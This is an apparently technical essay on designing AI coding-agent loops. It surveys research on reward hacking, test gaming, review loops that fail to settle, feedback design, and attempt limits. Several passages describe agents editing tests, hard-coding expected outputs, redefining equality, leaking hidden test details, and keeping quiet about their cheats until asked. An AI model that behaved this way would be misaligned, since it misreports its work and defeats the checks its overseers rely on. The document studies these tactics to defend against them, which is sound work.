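Pan, He and colleagues (2024) showed in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* that this can happen without any training, just by passing feedback back and forth. They started with 23 college application essays written by people. In each of five rounds, a model acting as judge scored each essay from 1 to 10 against a rubric and suggested improvements, and the same model, acting as author, rewrote it. They ran four versions of the experiment, varying how many earlier rounds the author and the judge could see, which produced 92 series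 of essays each for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

They also hired 23 people to score the essays with the same rubric. Three people graded each essay, and nobody saw two versions of the same essay.

With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human graders gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then climbed and stayed high, while the human scores lagged well behind and fell in the last round. Grammar and punctuation was the only part of the rubric where both sets of scores kept rising. A second copy of the judge, which saw each essay without its history, gave scores close to the human ones. So the model could grade these essays reasonably well, but not after taking part in the conversation that produced them.

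Shared history seems to have been the main cause. The gap was clear when the author and judge could see the same number of earlier rounds, and it was larger with three rounds than with one. When they could see different numbers of rounds, the gap was not statistically significant. This is another reason to give the reviewer in the password loop only the task and the diff.

The effect was weaker with GPT-4, whose later essays also improved according to the human graders. Both models are now old, and essay quality is much more subjective than whether a link expires. Pan and colleagues also did not test different models as author and judge.

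A more recent experiment was more reassuring. Zhang and Yang ran six rounds of revision on 40 research proposals, with a judge that kept no memory between rounds and a reviser from a different model family. The proposals improved by about 0.3 standard deviations when the judge scored them afresh. To check whether the improvement was specific to that judge, Zhang and Yang also had other models score the proposals, and compared the results with those for proposals revised without the judge's feedback. They found no sign of a moderate or large effect specific to the judge, though the experiment was too small to rule out a slight one. A judge with no memory is probably much safer than one that shares the author's conversation, at least over a few rounds.

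### Coding agents that pass tests without doing the task

Tests don't drift as a model's opinion does, but an agent can pass them without doing what the user asked. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often this happens in *ImpossibleBench*. They took programming tasks from two established benchmarks and changed the tests to contradict the written requirement, either by altering one expected answer or by adding a test that contradicted an existing one. They told the agent to follow the requirement if the tests conflicted with it, so any pass meant the agent had cheated.

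GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks with one altered answer when they came from real software projects, but only 2.9% when they were short, self-contained problems. To pass, the agents edited the tests, wrote code that recognised a test's input and returned the expected answer, redefined what "equal" meant, or counted calls so that the same input could get two different answers.

Across all the models, letting an agent resubmit after a failure raised cheating on the contradictory software tasks from 33% to 38% and honest passes on the original tasks from 80% to 83%.

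*Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) ran the short problems with newer models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 21.7% of the impossible tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 2.8% and Claude Haiku 5.5 passed 1.7%. Every cheat was a special case written into the solution. The agents did not always cheat in response to failed tests. Of the 55 cheats Ghosh analysed, 16 were already in the first version of the code, before the agent had run any tests.

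Most real tasks aren't impossible, so these figures don't show how often agents cheat in ordinary work. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks they could complete honestly. The agents had to build 30 substantial programs, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. They could see tests of individual features, but a hidden set tested the same features in combination, without adding new requirements.

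Nearly all the agents did very well on the visible tests, and many did badly on the hidden ones. In the most extreme case, an agent's compiler was just a table of correct outputs that the agent had worked out in advance for the visible test programs. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search procedure discarded it because its visible score was lower.

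Such deliberate tricks were rare. More often, the agent built each feature separately and the features didn't work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. *Countdown-Code* (2026) cautions that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones isn't by itself evidence of reward hacking, and *SpecBench* seems to go too far in calling all of these failures hacking. But the distinction matters less to the owner of a loop, because in both cases a program that doesn't work met the target.

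Neither more attempts nor additional visible tests reliably closed the gap. Tests that combined features cut it from 35 percentage points to 9 on the database task, but increased it by 25 points on the compiler task.

The rule for counting cheats can matter more than anything else in a measurement. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness, and the estimate depended on how it counted the attempts that involved cheating.

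| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

METR normally counts cheating attempts as failures, but it doesn't consider any of the three numbers robust. A loop's target should therefore state in advance what counts as cheating and that a cheating attempt fails, because a team that decides this after seeing the results can choose almost any answer it likes.

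### Defences and their limits

The most basic defence is to keep the worker from editing the tests. In *ImpossibleBench*, making the tests read-only worked well against Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by changing them, and did little harm to honest work. Read-only tests don't stop a worker from writing special cases into the solution. In Ghosh's experiment, the agents could edit the tests, but none of the 55 cheats left an edited test behind, so read-only tests would not have stopped any of them.

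Held-out checks are tests that the worker never sees. *EvilGenie* (2025), another benchmark of test gaming, holds back 30% of each task's tests, up to ten. The password team could show the agent a test that uses the link twice in a row and hold back one that opens it in two windows. Holding back only some tests is a compromise, because when Zhong and colleagues hid all the tests, cheating fell almost to zero but the agents also solved fewer of the original tasks.

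A hidden check also loses its value if the harness returns the details of each failure, because the agent can then fit its code to them. Some agents look for these details themselves. In METR's evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about a hidden test suite. It is safer to run the hidden checks once, at the end, in an environment where the agent's code can't send information back. *EvilGenie* warns, however, that agents often mix a real solution with special cases, and such code can still pass many of the hidden tests.

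A test for a fix should also fail on the old code and pass on the new code. If the test for double use passes before the agent has changed anything, it can't show that the agent fixed the problem. Zhong and colleagues used a similar check on their impossible tests, which a model had written. Each test had to fail on both the known correct solution and the untouched code. They discarded the 8.8% of single-answer changes to the software tasks that passed on either.

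This check shows that a test's result depends on the change, but it doesn't prove that the change is correct. Code that handles only the test's inputs can turn a failure into a pass without fixing the bug. A test can also fail at first for a trivial reason, such as calling a function that doesn't exist yet. The check doesn't apply when the task is to tidy up code without changing what it does, because the tests should pass both before and after.

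Forbidding code that treats a test's input specially and having a model look for it are two easier measures that help. Adding one sentence that forbade such code reduced Sonnet 5.5's cheats from 22 to 1 on the same 60 tasks, with no loss of honest passes. In Ghosh's experiment, which used short problems, a model judge caught all 55 cheats, while fixed rules caught 27. On the larger software tasks in *ImpossibleBench*, model judges caught only 42% to 65% of cheats. The AI reviewer in the password loop should look for such code, but the team shouldn't count on it to find every case.

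### When the target is wrong

One objection to a fixed target is that it preserves its author's mistakes. Suppose the requirement says that the reset link lasts 24 hours, but someone typed 24 minutes in the test. The loop will reject correct code until the attempts run out, or accept code that breaks the requirement. The agent may well notice the mistake, so one could argue that it should be allowed to correct the test.

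In Ghosh's pilot study, a small model worked on code with two contradictory tests, under instructions that didn't forbid editing them. In 9 of 12 runs it changed the offending test and openly reported the change, once saying it had "fixed a typo in the regression test". That may have been a sensible repair. But an agent that can't pass a sound test could make the same edit and give the same explanation. The harness can't distinguish the two, so someone who knows what the software is for has to decide.

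The agent should be able to object to the target but not change it. Zhong and colleagues tested this by letting agents stop and flag a faulty task for a person. On the contradictory software tasks, cheating fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for OpenAI's o3, with a fairly small loss of performance on the original tasks. Flagging helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. After a flag, the run ends, and a person either corrects the test and starts a new run or confirms that the test was right.

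This takes time, and it depends on the agent raising the problem, which agents often don't do. In Ghosh's experiment, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 volunteered nothing about their special cases in any of 52 cheats, but they described every one when Ghosh asked for a final report. A harness should therefore ask for such a report at the end of each run and send it to the person who decides on release, but not to the judge.

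## The feedback passed from one attempt to the next

When an attempt fails, the harness must decide how much of the judge's result to give the worker. In *The coming loop*, the developer Armin Ronacher (2026) argues that this signal doesn't have to be objective or binary, as long as it is useful enough to drive another iteration. This standard is low, because a loop can keep iterating without getting closer to its target.

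### What feedback can contain

In the agent's second attempt at the password change, the same reset link worked twice. The harness could report this to the agent in several ways.

| Kind of feedback | What the agent receives | What it can do next |
|---|---|---|
| Bare verdict | "rejected" | reread the whole change and guess |
| Score | "3 out of 5, previously 2" | keep the general approach and guess what is missing |
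| Failing test's output | "second use of link: expected refusal, got success" | reproduce the fault, and rerun the test before submitting |
| Located finding with evidence | the function that fails to mark a link as used, and the steps that use it twice | go straight to that function and check the claim |

*Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026) is a case study of an agent that repaired automated tests with no feedback except the outcome of running them again. Three of ten groups of test scenarios never converged. The worst produced 113 consecutive failure reports, each after 16 retries, and no runnable tests. An unstable environment caused some of the failures, and the agent could not distinguish these from failures caused by a mistake in the test.

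A score can also show whether an attempt got closer to the target, but a coarse score can mislead. After the third attempt at the password change, an agent that saw only that its score was still 3 might conclude that its partial repair was useless and remove it.

An agent can act on test output and on findings that name a location in the code. *Detect Repair Verify for Securing LLM Generated Code* (2026) found that repeated repair often made progress when the report named a location and the edit stayed local. When the report was vague, edits spread across files, and the agent used later rounds to undo side effects. A companion study, *Detect--Repair--Verify for LLM-Generated Code* (2026), found the clearest gains in single files and less stable results across whole projects.

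A finding can still be wrong, as Jin and Chen's experiment showed. Steps to reproduce the fault are valuable because the agent can try them before it edits anything.

The form of the feedback may matter more than the choice of model. *Is Three the Magic Number?* (2026) compared several repair tools and models and concluded that a loop's behaviour depended more on its orchestration, validation and feedback design than on the model it used.

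### Models that correct themselves

Two methods from 2023 established the idea that a model can improve its work by reading criticism of it. In Self-Refine, the same model writes an answer, criticises it and revises it. In Reflexion, as Macedo describes it, an agent turns a failed episode into a written lesson for its next try. The agent can learn something new from the failed episode, whereas Self-Refine adds no information from outside the model.

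*Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026) cites a 2024 finding by Huang and colleagues that language models do not reliably correct their reasoning errors without external feedback. Qiu and Gill's own results agree. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 77% of 105 programming tasks in one try, and the rate was the same after Self-Refine and after a separate call to the same model as reviewer, followed by one edit. The criticism from a separate session was more independent but apparently no more informative.

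Self-correction can also do harm. Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, had models look for bugs in a program, fix them and look again, for up to 100 rounds. The programs were 800 human-written solutions, some correct and some incorrect, to 20 competition problems. The models had no tests, no record of earlier rounds and no description of what the program should do.

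Write r for the share of broken programs that a round repairs, d for the share of working programs that it breaks, and p for the share that worked beforehand. A round increases the number of working programs only if

r(1 − p) > dp, or equivalently p < r / (r + d)

When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fixed one bug at a time, starting from correct programs, r was 6.2% and d was 29.3%. At those rates, a round does net harm once more than about 17% of the programs work. The model did better when it rewrote the whole file, repairing 10.1% and breaking 7.3% in runs that began with broken programs. Both models in the study were small and the conditions were harsh, so a current coding agent with a clear task should do much better. But the inequality applies to any loop that asks for repairs whether or not the code is broken.

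With tests, the harness stops when the code passes, so the model isn't prompted to repair working code. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026), letting four models repair their failures raised the share of 50 hard problems they solved by 2 to 16 percentage points. Each of the 2-point gains, however, was only one extra problem.

Newer models still have this difficulty, at least on open-ended work. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports on a July 2026 preprint in which agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 wrote research papers and revised them using AI review tools. The reviews identified many of the problems that human experts later raised, but the agents largely failed to fix them and gave too much weight to the most lenient reviewer. Research papers are much harder to check than code, but the experiment shows that accurate feedback doesn't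 help much when the agent can't act on it.

### Loops that do not settle

Kevin Mahoney titled an August 2026 post *AI Review Loops Don't Always Stabilise*, disputing the idea that the list of findings shrinks with every round, as developers often expect. The news digest Four Signals listed the post.

*When AI Reviewers Cannot Agree*, published in July 2026 by the software security company Contrast Security, describes a case very similar to the password loop. An agent had to build a secure way for users to change their email address, with a password check and a confirmation message to the old address. It built this correctly but left the previous route open, so anyone could skip the confirmation.

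The security reviewer reported the bypass. The agent then made the old route refuse every request that contained an email address, which broke other parts of the program that routinely sent back the whole user record. The agent repaired that damage in the second round, and four reviewers reported the bypass again. The run ended after three rounds because it reached its limit, with the bypass still open and 37 findings, seven of them blocking.

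The reviewers agreed about the fault but worded the remedy differently. One wanted the old route to reject the email field, another to strip it out and a third to ignore it. The agent received these in a flat list, and Contrast Security believes the agent failed because no single edit satisfied them all. This explanation is plausible but untested, since it rests on one run. The company adds that most of its runs converge. It would still be sensible for a harness to merge findings about the same fault and state one required behaviour before the agent starts editing.

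*Does Fixing Break Security?* (Agyekum and Santos, 2026) measured how often a repair breaks something that worked. Models wrote configuration files for cloud services, a scanner checked the files against security rules, and the models had up to five rounds to repair the errors. In 24.8% of repair steps, the new version failed at least one check that the previous version had passed.

Much of this was due to the counting method, because one check can apply to several resources and pass for one while failing for another. When Agyekum and Santos counted a check as broken only if it passed for every resource before the repair and failed for every resource after it, the rate fell to 5.2%. The stricter count misses some real damage, such as one of two storage areas losing its encryption, so the true rate is probably between the two figures. On the looser count, 36.6% of the broken checks later recovered.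 Steps that broke a check changed 2.6 times as much code as the others, which is a reason to ask for small repairs.

However, Wang-Lin and colleagues found more endless cycles when the model fixed one bug at a time than when it rewrote the file. In one cycle, the model removed a "+ 1" from a length calculation, put it back in the next round, and would have kept alternating forever. Both times, its written explanation supported the opposite edit. Some cycles alternated between working and broken code, so whether the result worked depended on the round in which the loop stopped.

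A loop can get stuck in a third way, when the reviewer finds something new every round. joshtronic (2026), a developer who had an agent work on its own code, describes a reviewer that kept requesting changes to large pull requests until the system escalated to him. A talk listed by AI Tinkerers began with a review that still produced reasons not to ship on its thirteenth pass.

New findings can appear even if the work hasn't changed. Ahmed (2026), in *This Loop Keeps Finding Bugs My AI Swears Don't Exist*, gave one design to the same model in three sessions. The model found nothing wrong in the first session, five gaps in the second and three more in the third. A single review produces only a sample of the possible objections, so another round will often produce different ones.

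Few studies count findings round by round. *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (Calboreanu, 2026) does so for 7,152 lines of written instructions that governed seven agents. Nine rounds of audit and repair produced 15, 8, 12, 2, 8, 1, 4, 1 and 0 findings. The count fell overall but rose three times, and 14 of the 51 defects were found after the fourth round, when the loop might have seemed almost finished. Some repairs may have caused new inconsistencies, but Calboreanu also broadened the audit between rounds, so we can't tell from the counts how many later findings were new defects and how many were older ones that the broader audit caught.

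The system in the AI Tinkerers talk addresses this with a frozen list of required behaviours, with evidence attached to each. In the password loop, a late complaint about a variable name would then not block the run. But the list may omit something serious, such as use of the link in two windows. It seems best to record new findings outside the list for the person who decides on release, who can start another run if necessary. Rules that detect a lack of progress can end the other kinds of stalled run.

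### Adversarial Review: settling the findings before editing

Qiu and Gill's Adversarial Review tries to resolve disagreements before the worker sees them by adding a critic that checks the review.

1. The main agent writes a version of the code and keeps a log of its changes.
2. The reviewer examines the code and writes a review.
3. A new critic examines the review and accepts or challenges it.
4. If they disagree, the reviewer responds with a revised review and the critic examines it again. This inner loop runs for at most five rounds, and nobody edits the code during it.
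5. If both agreed immediately that the code had no flaws, the procedure accepts it. Otherwise the main agent edits the code using the settled review, and the outer loop starts a new review of the new version.

In the password loop, the reviewer might report that the link works twice and speculate that the email could arrive late. The critic could challenge the speculation, and the coding agent would receive only the real fault. Freezing the code also ensures that the reviewer and critic always assess the same version.

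Qiu and Gill built up the method in stages on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming problems, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 in every role. They evaluated the final code with hidden tests.

| Method | Agents | Tasks solved, of 105 | Hard tasks solved, of 57 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One try, no review | 1 | 77% | 35 |
| Self-Refine | 1 | 77% | 35 |
| One reviewer | 2 | 77% | 36 |
| Two independent reviewers | 3 | 75% | 34 |
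| MARS: three reviewers and one that combines their reports | 5 | 82% | 39 |
| Adversarial Review | 3 | 87% | 43 |

Adversarial Review solved about five more tasks than MARS, which could easily be chance. Its lead of about ten tasks over the simpler methods is more convincing, but the methods with one or two reviewers allowed only one edit. Some of the gain may therefore come from extra attempts and computation rather than from the disagreement.

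The second experiment tested only the inner loop, on 100 real pull requests. A GPT-5.2 judge compared each method's comments with those of the human reviewers. The measure was F1, which combines the share of a method's comments that matched a human comment with the share of human comments that the method found. Adversarial Review scored 0.457, the lowest of four methods, and a single reviewer scored 0.495.

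Qiu and Gill attributed the poor result to what they call false consensus. In one case, the critic agreed with the reviewer's vague concerns and added another. In a second, it reported a real bug, then withdrew the finding when the reviewer replied confidently without citing any code.

They changed the prompts so that the critic had to agree with a finding, cite code that contradicted it, or raise a concern without such proof. The reviewer then had to settle each concern by citing code that confirmed or refuted the bug. The score rose to 0.533, the highest of the four. But they based the change on failures from the same 100 pull requests, so the improvement needs confirmation on new ones.

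The third experiment used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 reported problems in real open-source projects. Adversarial Review fixed 75.2% of them, compared with 72.6% for MARS and 71.6% for Claude Code alone. It used about 4.5 times as many tokens (the units of text model providers charge for) as Claude Code alone. This version is weaker as a bounded loop because the main agent, following written instructions, decided for itself whether and when to call the reviewer and critic.

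Two cases show how the exchange can help or harm. In a plotting library, clearing a chart lost the settings that hid some labels. Patches from the other methods restored the settings afterwards and failed the hidden tests, while the critic directed the agent to the reset that erased the settings. In an astronomy library, the task was to add one option to a file writer. The reviewer asked what would happen if a user called a separate reading function, and the critic didn't object that this was beyond the task. The agent then made unnecessary changes that caused the patch to fail. A critic should therefore check both that a finding is true and that it belongs to the task.

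### How much to reveal

Feedback that helps the agent repair a fault also reveals what the judge checks. If the reviewer reports that a single-use link works twice in a row, the agent may block only that sequence and leave the link usable in two windows. This can happen without any intent to hack the reward, because the agent has repaired the example it was given.

There is little data on how often loops satisfy the judge's checks but miss the real requirement. fitz2882, who wrote LoopGain, a tool that detects when a loop has converged, regraded the tool's own benchmark against a fuller set of hidden tests. Of the code-writing runs that had converged, 4.5% had passed every check in the loop but failed the hidden tests. The figure comes from a forum post and depends heavily on how good the original checks were. Agyekum and Santos cite a more worrying result from Chen and colleagues, who found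 that requiring code to pass a security scanner increased hidden security damage from 12.5% to 20.8%.

A good compromise is to describe the required behaviour in general terms and give one example. Withholding all detail would be worse, given how poorly the test-repair agent did with bare verdicts. The harness could tell the password agent that a link must work at most once, however many windows are open, and give it the steps for using the link twice in a row. It would keep the other variants for the hidden check at the end.

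### Fresh or accumulated context

The harness also determines how much of the earlier attempts the worker can see. Ronacher notes that the harness may continue the same session or start a fresh one with modified context. Huntley's Ralph loop always starts a fresh session.

The case for starting each attempt in a new session is that a long session fills up with failed ideas and outdated output. Macedo points out that models pay least attention to material deep inside a long context. Ahmed got better reviews of his plans from new sessions than from another round in the same chat, though this is one developer's experience. Danjou, in *The Hidden Corruption Tax of AI Delegation*, describes a 2026 Microsoft Research study in which leading models damaged an average of 25% of a document's content over 20 editing steps. The damage grew with the number of steps and with irrelevant files in the context.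 A new session removes the irrelevant files but doesn't repair damage already in the document.

An agent with no memory of earlier attempts can repeat its mistakes. The model that kept removing and restoring the "+ 1" was given only the current code, so it had no record of having already tried both versions. Wang-Lin and colleagues didn't run the same loop with a history, so it is unclear how often memory would have broken the cycle.

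A fresh session with a short written record seems to be the best default for the worker. The password agent needs the task, the current code, the open findings and a note of the repairs it has tried and their test results. The record should leave out the agent's own conclusions. If the agent notes after its second attempt that double use is "fixed", the next session may accept this and look elsewhere.

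The essay experiment by Pan and colleagues is a strong reason not to have the judge share a conversation with the agent. But a reviewer with no memory at all may ask on one attempt that a link return an error, then object to that error on the next. The harness can give the reviewer a list of earlier findings and the behaviour agreed for each. The reviewer can then check whether each fault is gone without reading the agent's account of the fix.

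## Attempt limits and budgets

An attempt limit guarantees that a loop ends, but every attempt it allows gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. A team setting the limit has to weigh the chance of finding sound work against the risk of accepting defective work and the cost of extra attempts.

### Why a loop with a limit must end

The harness keeps a counter that starts at zero. Before each attempt, it compares the counter with the limit m. If the counter is lower, the harness adds one, runs the worker and then runs the judge. The run ends if the judge passes the work. Nothing lowers the counter, so the run has at most m attempts.

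Bhardwaj and colleagues prove this assuming that each call to the worker and the judge ends. If the password agent waits forever for a web page during its second attempt, the harness never checks the attempt counter again, so only a time limit can end the attempt.

They also tested a limit of ten attempts with a simple worker that repaired one faulty record per attempt. With eight faulty records the run took eight attempts, and with twelve or sixteen it stopped at ten.

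A run can end without achieving anything. When Bhardwaj and colleagues first compared four commercial agents, one used up all its attempts on every task, while the other three succeeded on their first try. The one agent failed because the researchers' setup had denied it permission to write files. It also worked in its own scratch folder, so the workspace the judge checked never changed.

### Loops that reopen earlier work

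Suppose the password team splits its feature into three linked loops. The first writes the code, with a limit of 5 attempts. The second writes the email, with a limit of 3. The third gets the whole feature working on a trial copy of the website, with a limit of 2. If the run never returns to an earlier loop, it makes at most 10 attempts.

But the third loop may fail because of a fault in the code that the first judge missed. The harness can then make a repair, which reopens an earlier loop and every loop that depends on it. The reopened loops get their full limits back, because otherwise they might have no attempts left. The simple proof then no longer holds, because the counters return to zero.

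Bhardwaj and colleagues restore the guarantee with a limit R on the number of repairs in the whole run. The run then makes one first pass and at most R further passes, and no pass can use more attempts than the sum of the separate limits:

total attempts ≤ (R + 1) × (m₁ + m₂ + m₃)

With R = 2, the password team's limit is (2 + 1) × (5 + 3 + 2) = 30 attempts.

The run must end because it can gain more attempts only R times. Each attempt reduces the number left in the current pass. A repair raises that number but uses up one of the R repairs, and nothing can add more repairs.

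The bound is often higher than necessary. If every repair reopened only the second and third loops, the run would make at most 10 + 5 + 5 = 20 attempts. The larger figure is useful because anyone can calculate it from the settings before the run.

The loops should share a single repair count that no repair restores. Suppose instead that each loop had its own count of two repairs, and reopening a loop restored that count along with its attempts. If the third loop failed, it would use one repair to reopen the first loop. Since the third loop depends on the first, it would reopen too and get both of its repairs back. It could repeat this forever. Separate counts would also work if nothing restored them, but two repairs each for the second and third loops would raise the limit to four repairs and 50 attempts.

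The attempt count must also survive a crash. Bhardwaj and colleagues read it from the run's stored record, not from memory. When they removed this safeguard to see whether a test would detect the change, the test never finished, because each restart set the count back to zero.

Most runs use fewer attempts than the bound allows. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) considers a chain of N steps with up to r tries each, which can take N × r attempts. Even in the worst case, the expected number of attempts grows only in proportion to N + Nr / log(N + 1). A step that keeps failing uses many attempts but is also likely to reach its limit and end the run.

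### How judge errors add up

Suppose a defective patch has a 20% chance of passing a noisy judge, and the worker submits it five times unchanged. The chance that the judge rejects it every time is 0.8⁵, or 33%, so the patch has a 67% chance of passing at least once. The harness should therefore refuse to judge the same patch twice.

This calculation assumes that each verdict is independent. If the judge always passes the same one in five defective patches and always rejects the rest, the chance that a defective patch passes stays at 20% however many times it is resubmitted. Deterministic checks behave this way, while a model judge usually falls between these two cases.

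Usually the worker changes the patch between attempts. Let p be the chance that an attempt is sound, α the false accept rate and β the false reject rate. On each attempt:

- the judge accepts sound work with probability a = p(1 − β)
- the judge accepts defective work with probability b = (1 − p)α
- the judge accepts something with probability s = a + b

The chance that a run of at most m attempts ends by accepting defective work is

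(b / s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᵐ)

The first factor is the share of accepted work that is defective. The second is the chance that the judge accepts something within m attempts. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the matching formula for sound work, with a in place of b.

Take a judge with 10% false accepts and 10% false rejects, and a worker that is right only 5% of the time.

| Attempt limit | Run accepts defective work | Run accepts sound work | Run accepts nothing |
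|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 4.5% | 86% |
| 5 | 36% | 17% | 47% |
| 10 | 53% | 25% | 22% |
| none | 68% | 32% | 0% |

The judge is right 90% of the time, but most of the work it accepts is defective because so little of the worker's output is sound. Raising the limit from five attempts to ten adds about 8 sound results and 17 defective ones per 100 runs. If the worker were right half the time, the same judge would accept defective work in only about 10% of runs limited to five attempts.

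The last row describes a loop that retries until an attempt passes. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) also shows that such a loop accepts wrong work with probability b / s and stops after 1 / s attempts on average, which is about seven here.

All these figures assume that attempts are independent and that p, α and β stay the same throughout the run, which is not true of real loops.

Feedback should make the worker more likely to be right on later attempts, but it also reveals what the judge checks, so the false accept rate can rise too. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut, 2026) presents a method for this problem that decides when to stop while controlling the share of accepted proposals that are false. The method was tested on synthetic data and protein design, so its value for code is unknown.

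Tasks also differ in difficulty. In Iyengar's data, a small Llama model solved mathematics problems on 27% of attempts on average. If all the problems were equally hard, it would solve 96% of them within ten attempts. It actually solved 61%, because it almost always failed on 44 of the 128 problems.

Judges repeat their mistakes as well. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers in another mathematics set were each accepted by at least six of eight model judges. In *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026), all four of a judge's false accepts came from runs of the same task. The upper bound on its false accept rate was about 0.20 when counted by run and about 0.37 when counted by task. A team that measures its judge on many attempts at a few tasks will therefore be too confident in the result.

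### When a second judge makes things worse

Bhardwaj and colleagues proved that requiring a second judge to agree can't raise the false accept rate on any single attempt. The requirement can still lead to more defective releases over a whole run.

Suppose the worker produces sound work half the time and has at most five attempts. The first judge never rejects sound work and passes 10% of defective work. The second judge rejects half of the sound work and none of the defective work.

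| Judges | Run accepts defective work | Run accepts sound work | Run accepts nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge alone | 8.9% | 89.2% | 1.8% |
| Both must pass the work | 13.9% | 69.3% | 16.8% |

Both judges have a 5% chance of accepting defective work on each attempt. But the second judge rejects sound work that would have ended the run, so the worker has to try again, and each new attempt carries another 5% risk.

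Under the same independence assumption, a second judge reduces defective releases at any attempt limit if it rejects a larger share of the defective work that reaches it than of the sound work. Most of the models Jin and Chen tested would easily meet this condition, but the programs in their experiment had not already passed a test suite. The AI reviewer may miss the same bugs that the password loop's tests miss, so the team should measure it on changes that passed those tests.

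Asking several judges to vote can fail for a similar reason. Iyengar compared one call to a randomly chosen model judge with a majority vote of nine calls. On the mathematics answers, the vote raised acceptance of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5% and of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. Acceptance of wrong answers rose more in proportion, so the extra calls brought no benefit. On a set of hard science questions, the vote accepted fewer wrong answers and more correct ones, and raised the success rate by 1.2 to 4.8 percentage points.

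### Choosing the limit

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied a loop in which a model writes new solutions until one passes the tests. The HumanEval benchmark's ordinary tests served as the judge, and a larger hidden set showed which accepted solutions worked. More attempts can't remove the wrong solutions that pass the judge, so they limit accuracy no matter how much a team spends. Some weaker models could not have matched GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt, even with unlimited attempts of their own.

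Stroebl and colleagues then gave each correct solution a value of 1 and each defective one a penalty, and looked for the best attempt limit. When the penalty was 4, the best limit was five or fewer for all four models in the comparison, even though attempts were free. With a high enough penalty, the best choice was to make no attempts.

The best limit is finite because tasks differ in difficulty. If all tasks were equally hard, every attempt would have the same odds, and if attempts also used no resources, it would be best either to make no attempts or to set no limit. In practice, the easy tasks pass within a few attempts. The tasks that remain are mostly hard, and a pass on a hard task is more likely to be a false accept. A pass on the fifth attempt is therefore more likely to be false than a pass on the first.

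These exact limits may not suit a repair loop, because the models tested are now old and received no feedback between attempts. A worker with good feedback may well produce sound work later in a run. Stroebl and colleagues also had no evidence on how much harm a defect does in a real deployment.

A better worker can also make the judge less reliable. Iyengar found that HumanEval's tests passed 1.5% of the wrong solutions by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o, a stronger model that made fewer mistakes. A team that changes its worker should measure its judge's reliability again.

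Iyengar's method uses a pilot to set the number of attempts. The team runs the worker several times on a set of tasks, labels the results as right or wrong, records the judge's verdicts and fits the formula to the data. The resulting plans came within 0.8 percentage points of the best plan in hindsight, while every fixed rule in the comparison lost at least 2.5 points in some setting.

One test used a model to screen patches meant to fix real software problems. When the worker had one attempt, screening lowered the share of problems solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the model rejected correct patches and the worker could not try again. Iyengar's method selected no screening for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two and a stricter one for four or more. It therefore makes sense to choose the threshold and the attempt limit together before the run.

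*Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026) examines loops that repair earlier work instead of starting over. It concludes that no fixed number of rounds is safe in every setting, because the same confidence in the current version can justify another round in one setting and stopping in another.

The password team could start with a limit of five attempts and record which attempt passes in each run and whether a person later finds a defect. If most of the code that passes on the fourth or fifth attempt is defective, a limit of three would be better.

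### Enforced limits and prompted limits

A harness can enforce a limit, or the limit can appear only as an instruction in the prompt. Dhruv, Knobbe and colleagues tried both while translating MCFM, a large particle physics program, from Fortran to C++ (*Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering*, 2026). They ran the task fourteen times from the same version of the code, with 445 files to choose from.

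Two numerical checks decided whether a translation was correct. The first tested whether a benchmark used the translated file, by altering the file and confirming that the benchmark result changed. The second then tested whether the unaltered file reproduced the original program's result within a fixed tolerance. The agents worked on groups of about five files, and a script stopped them from opening a new group while three finished groups awaited human approval.

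Dhruv and colleagues compared three setups:

- a multi-agent workflow in Claude Code, where several agents translated files in parallel and another combined and checked the results, with limits stated in the prompts
- an author–reviewer loop of at most five cycles in CodeScribe, their own harness, which enforced the limits
- the same author–reviewer loop in Claude Code, with limits stated in the prompts

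| Setup and model | Runs | Files translated per run | Cost per run | Cost per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent, Opus 5 alone or with Sonnet 5 | 3 | 13–16 | $31.65–43.68 | $1.98–2.91 |
| Enforced loop, Opus 5 | 3 | 12–15 | $12.87–15.69 | $0.95–1.07 |
| Enforced loop, GPT-5.6 Sol | 3 | 4–10 | $6.38–10.06 | $1.01–1.60 |
| Enforced loop, Sonnet 5 | 2 | 3 | $5.83–6.27 | $1.94–2.09 |
| Prompted loop, Opus 5 | 2 | 13–15 | $17.76–24.50 | $1.18–1.88 |
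| Prompted loop, Sonnet 5 | 1 | 3 | $3.37 | $1.12 |

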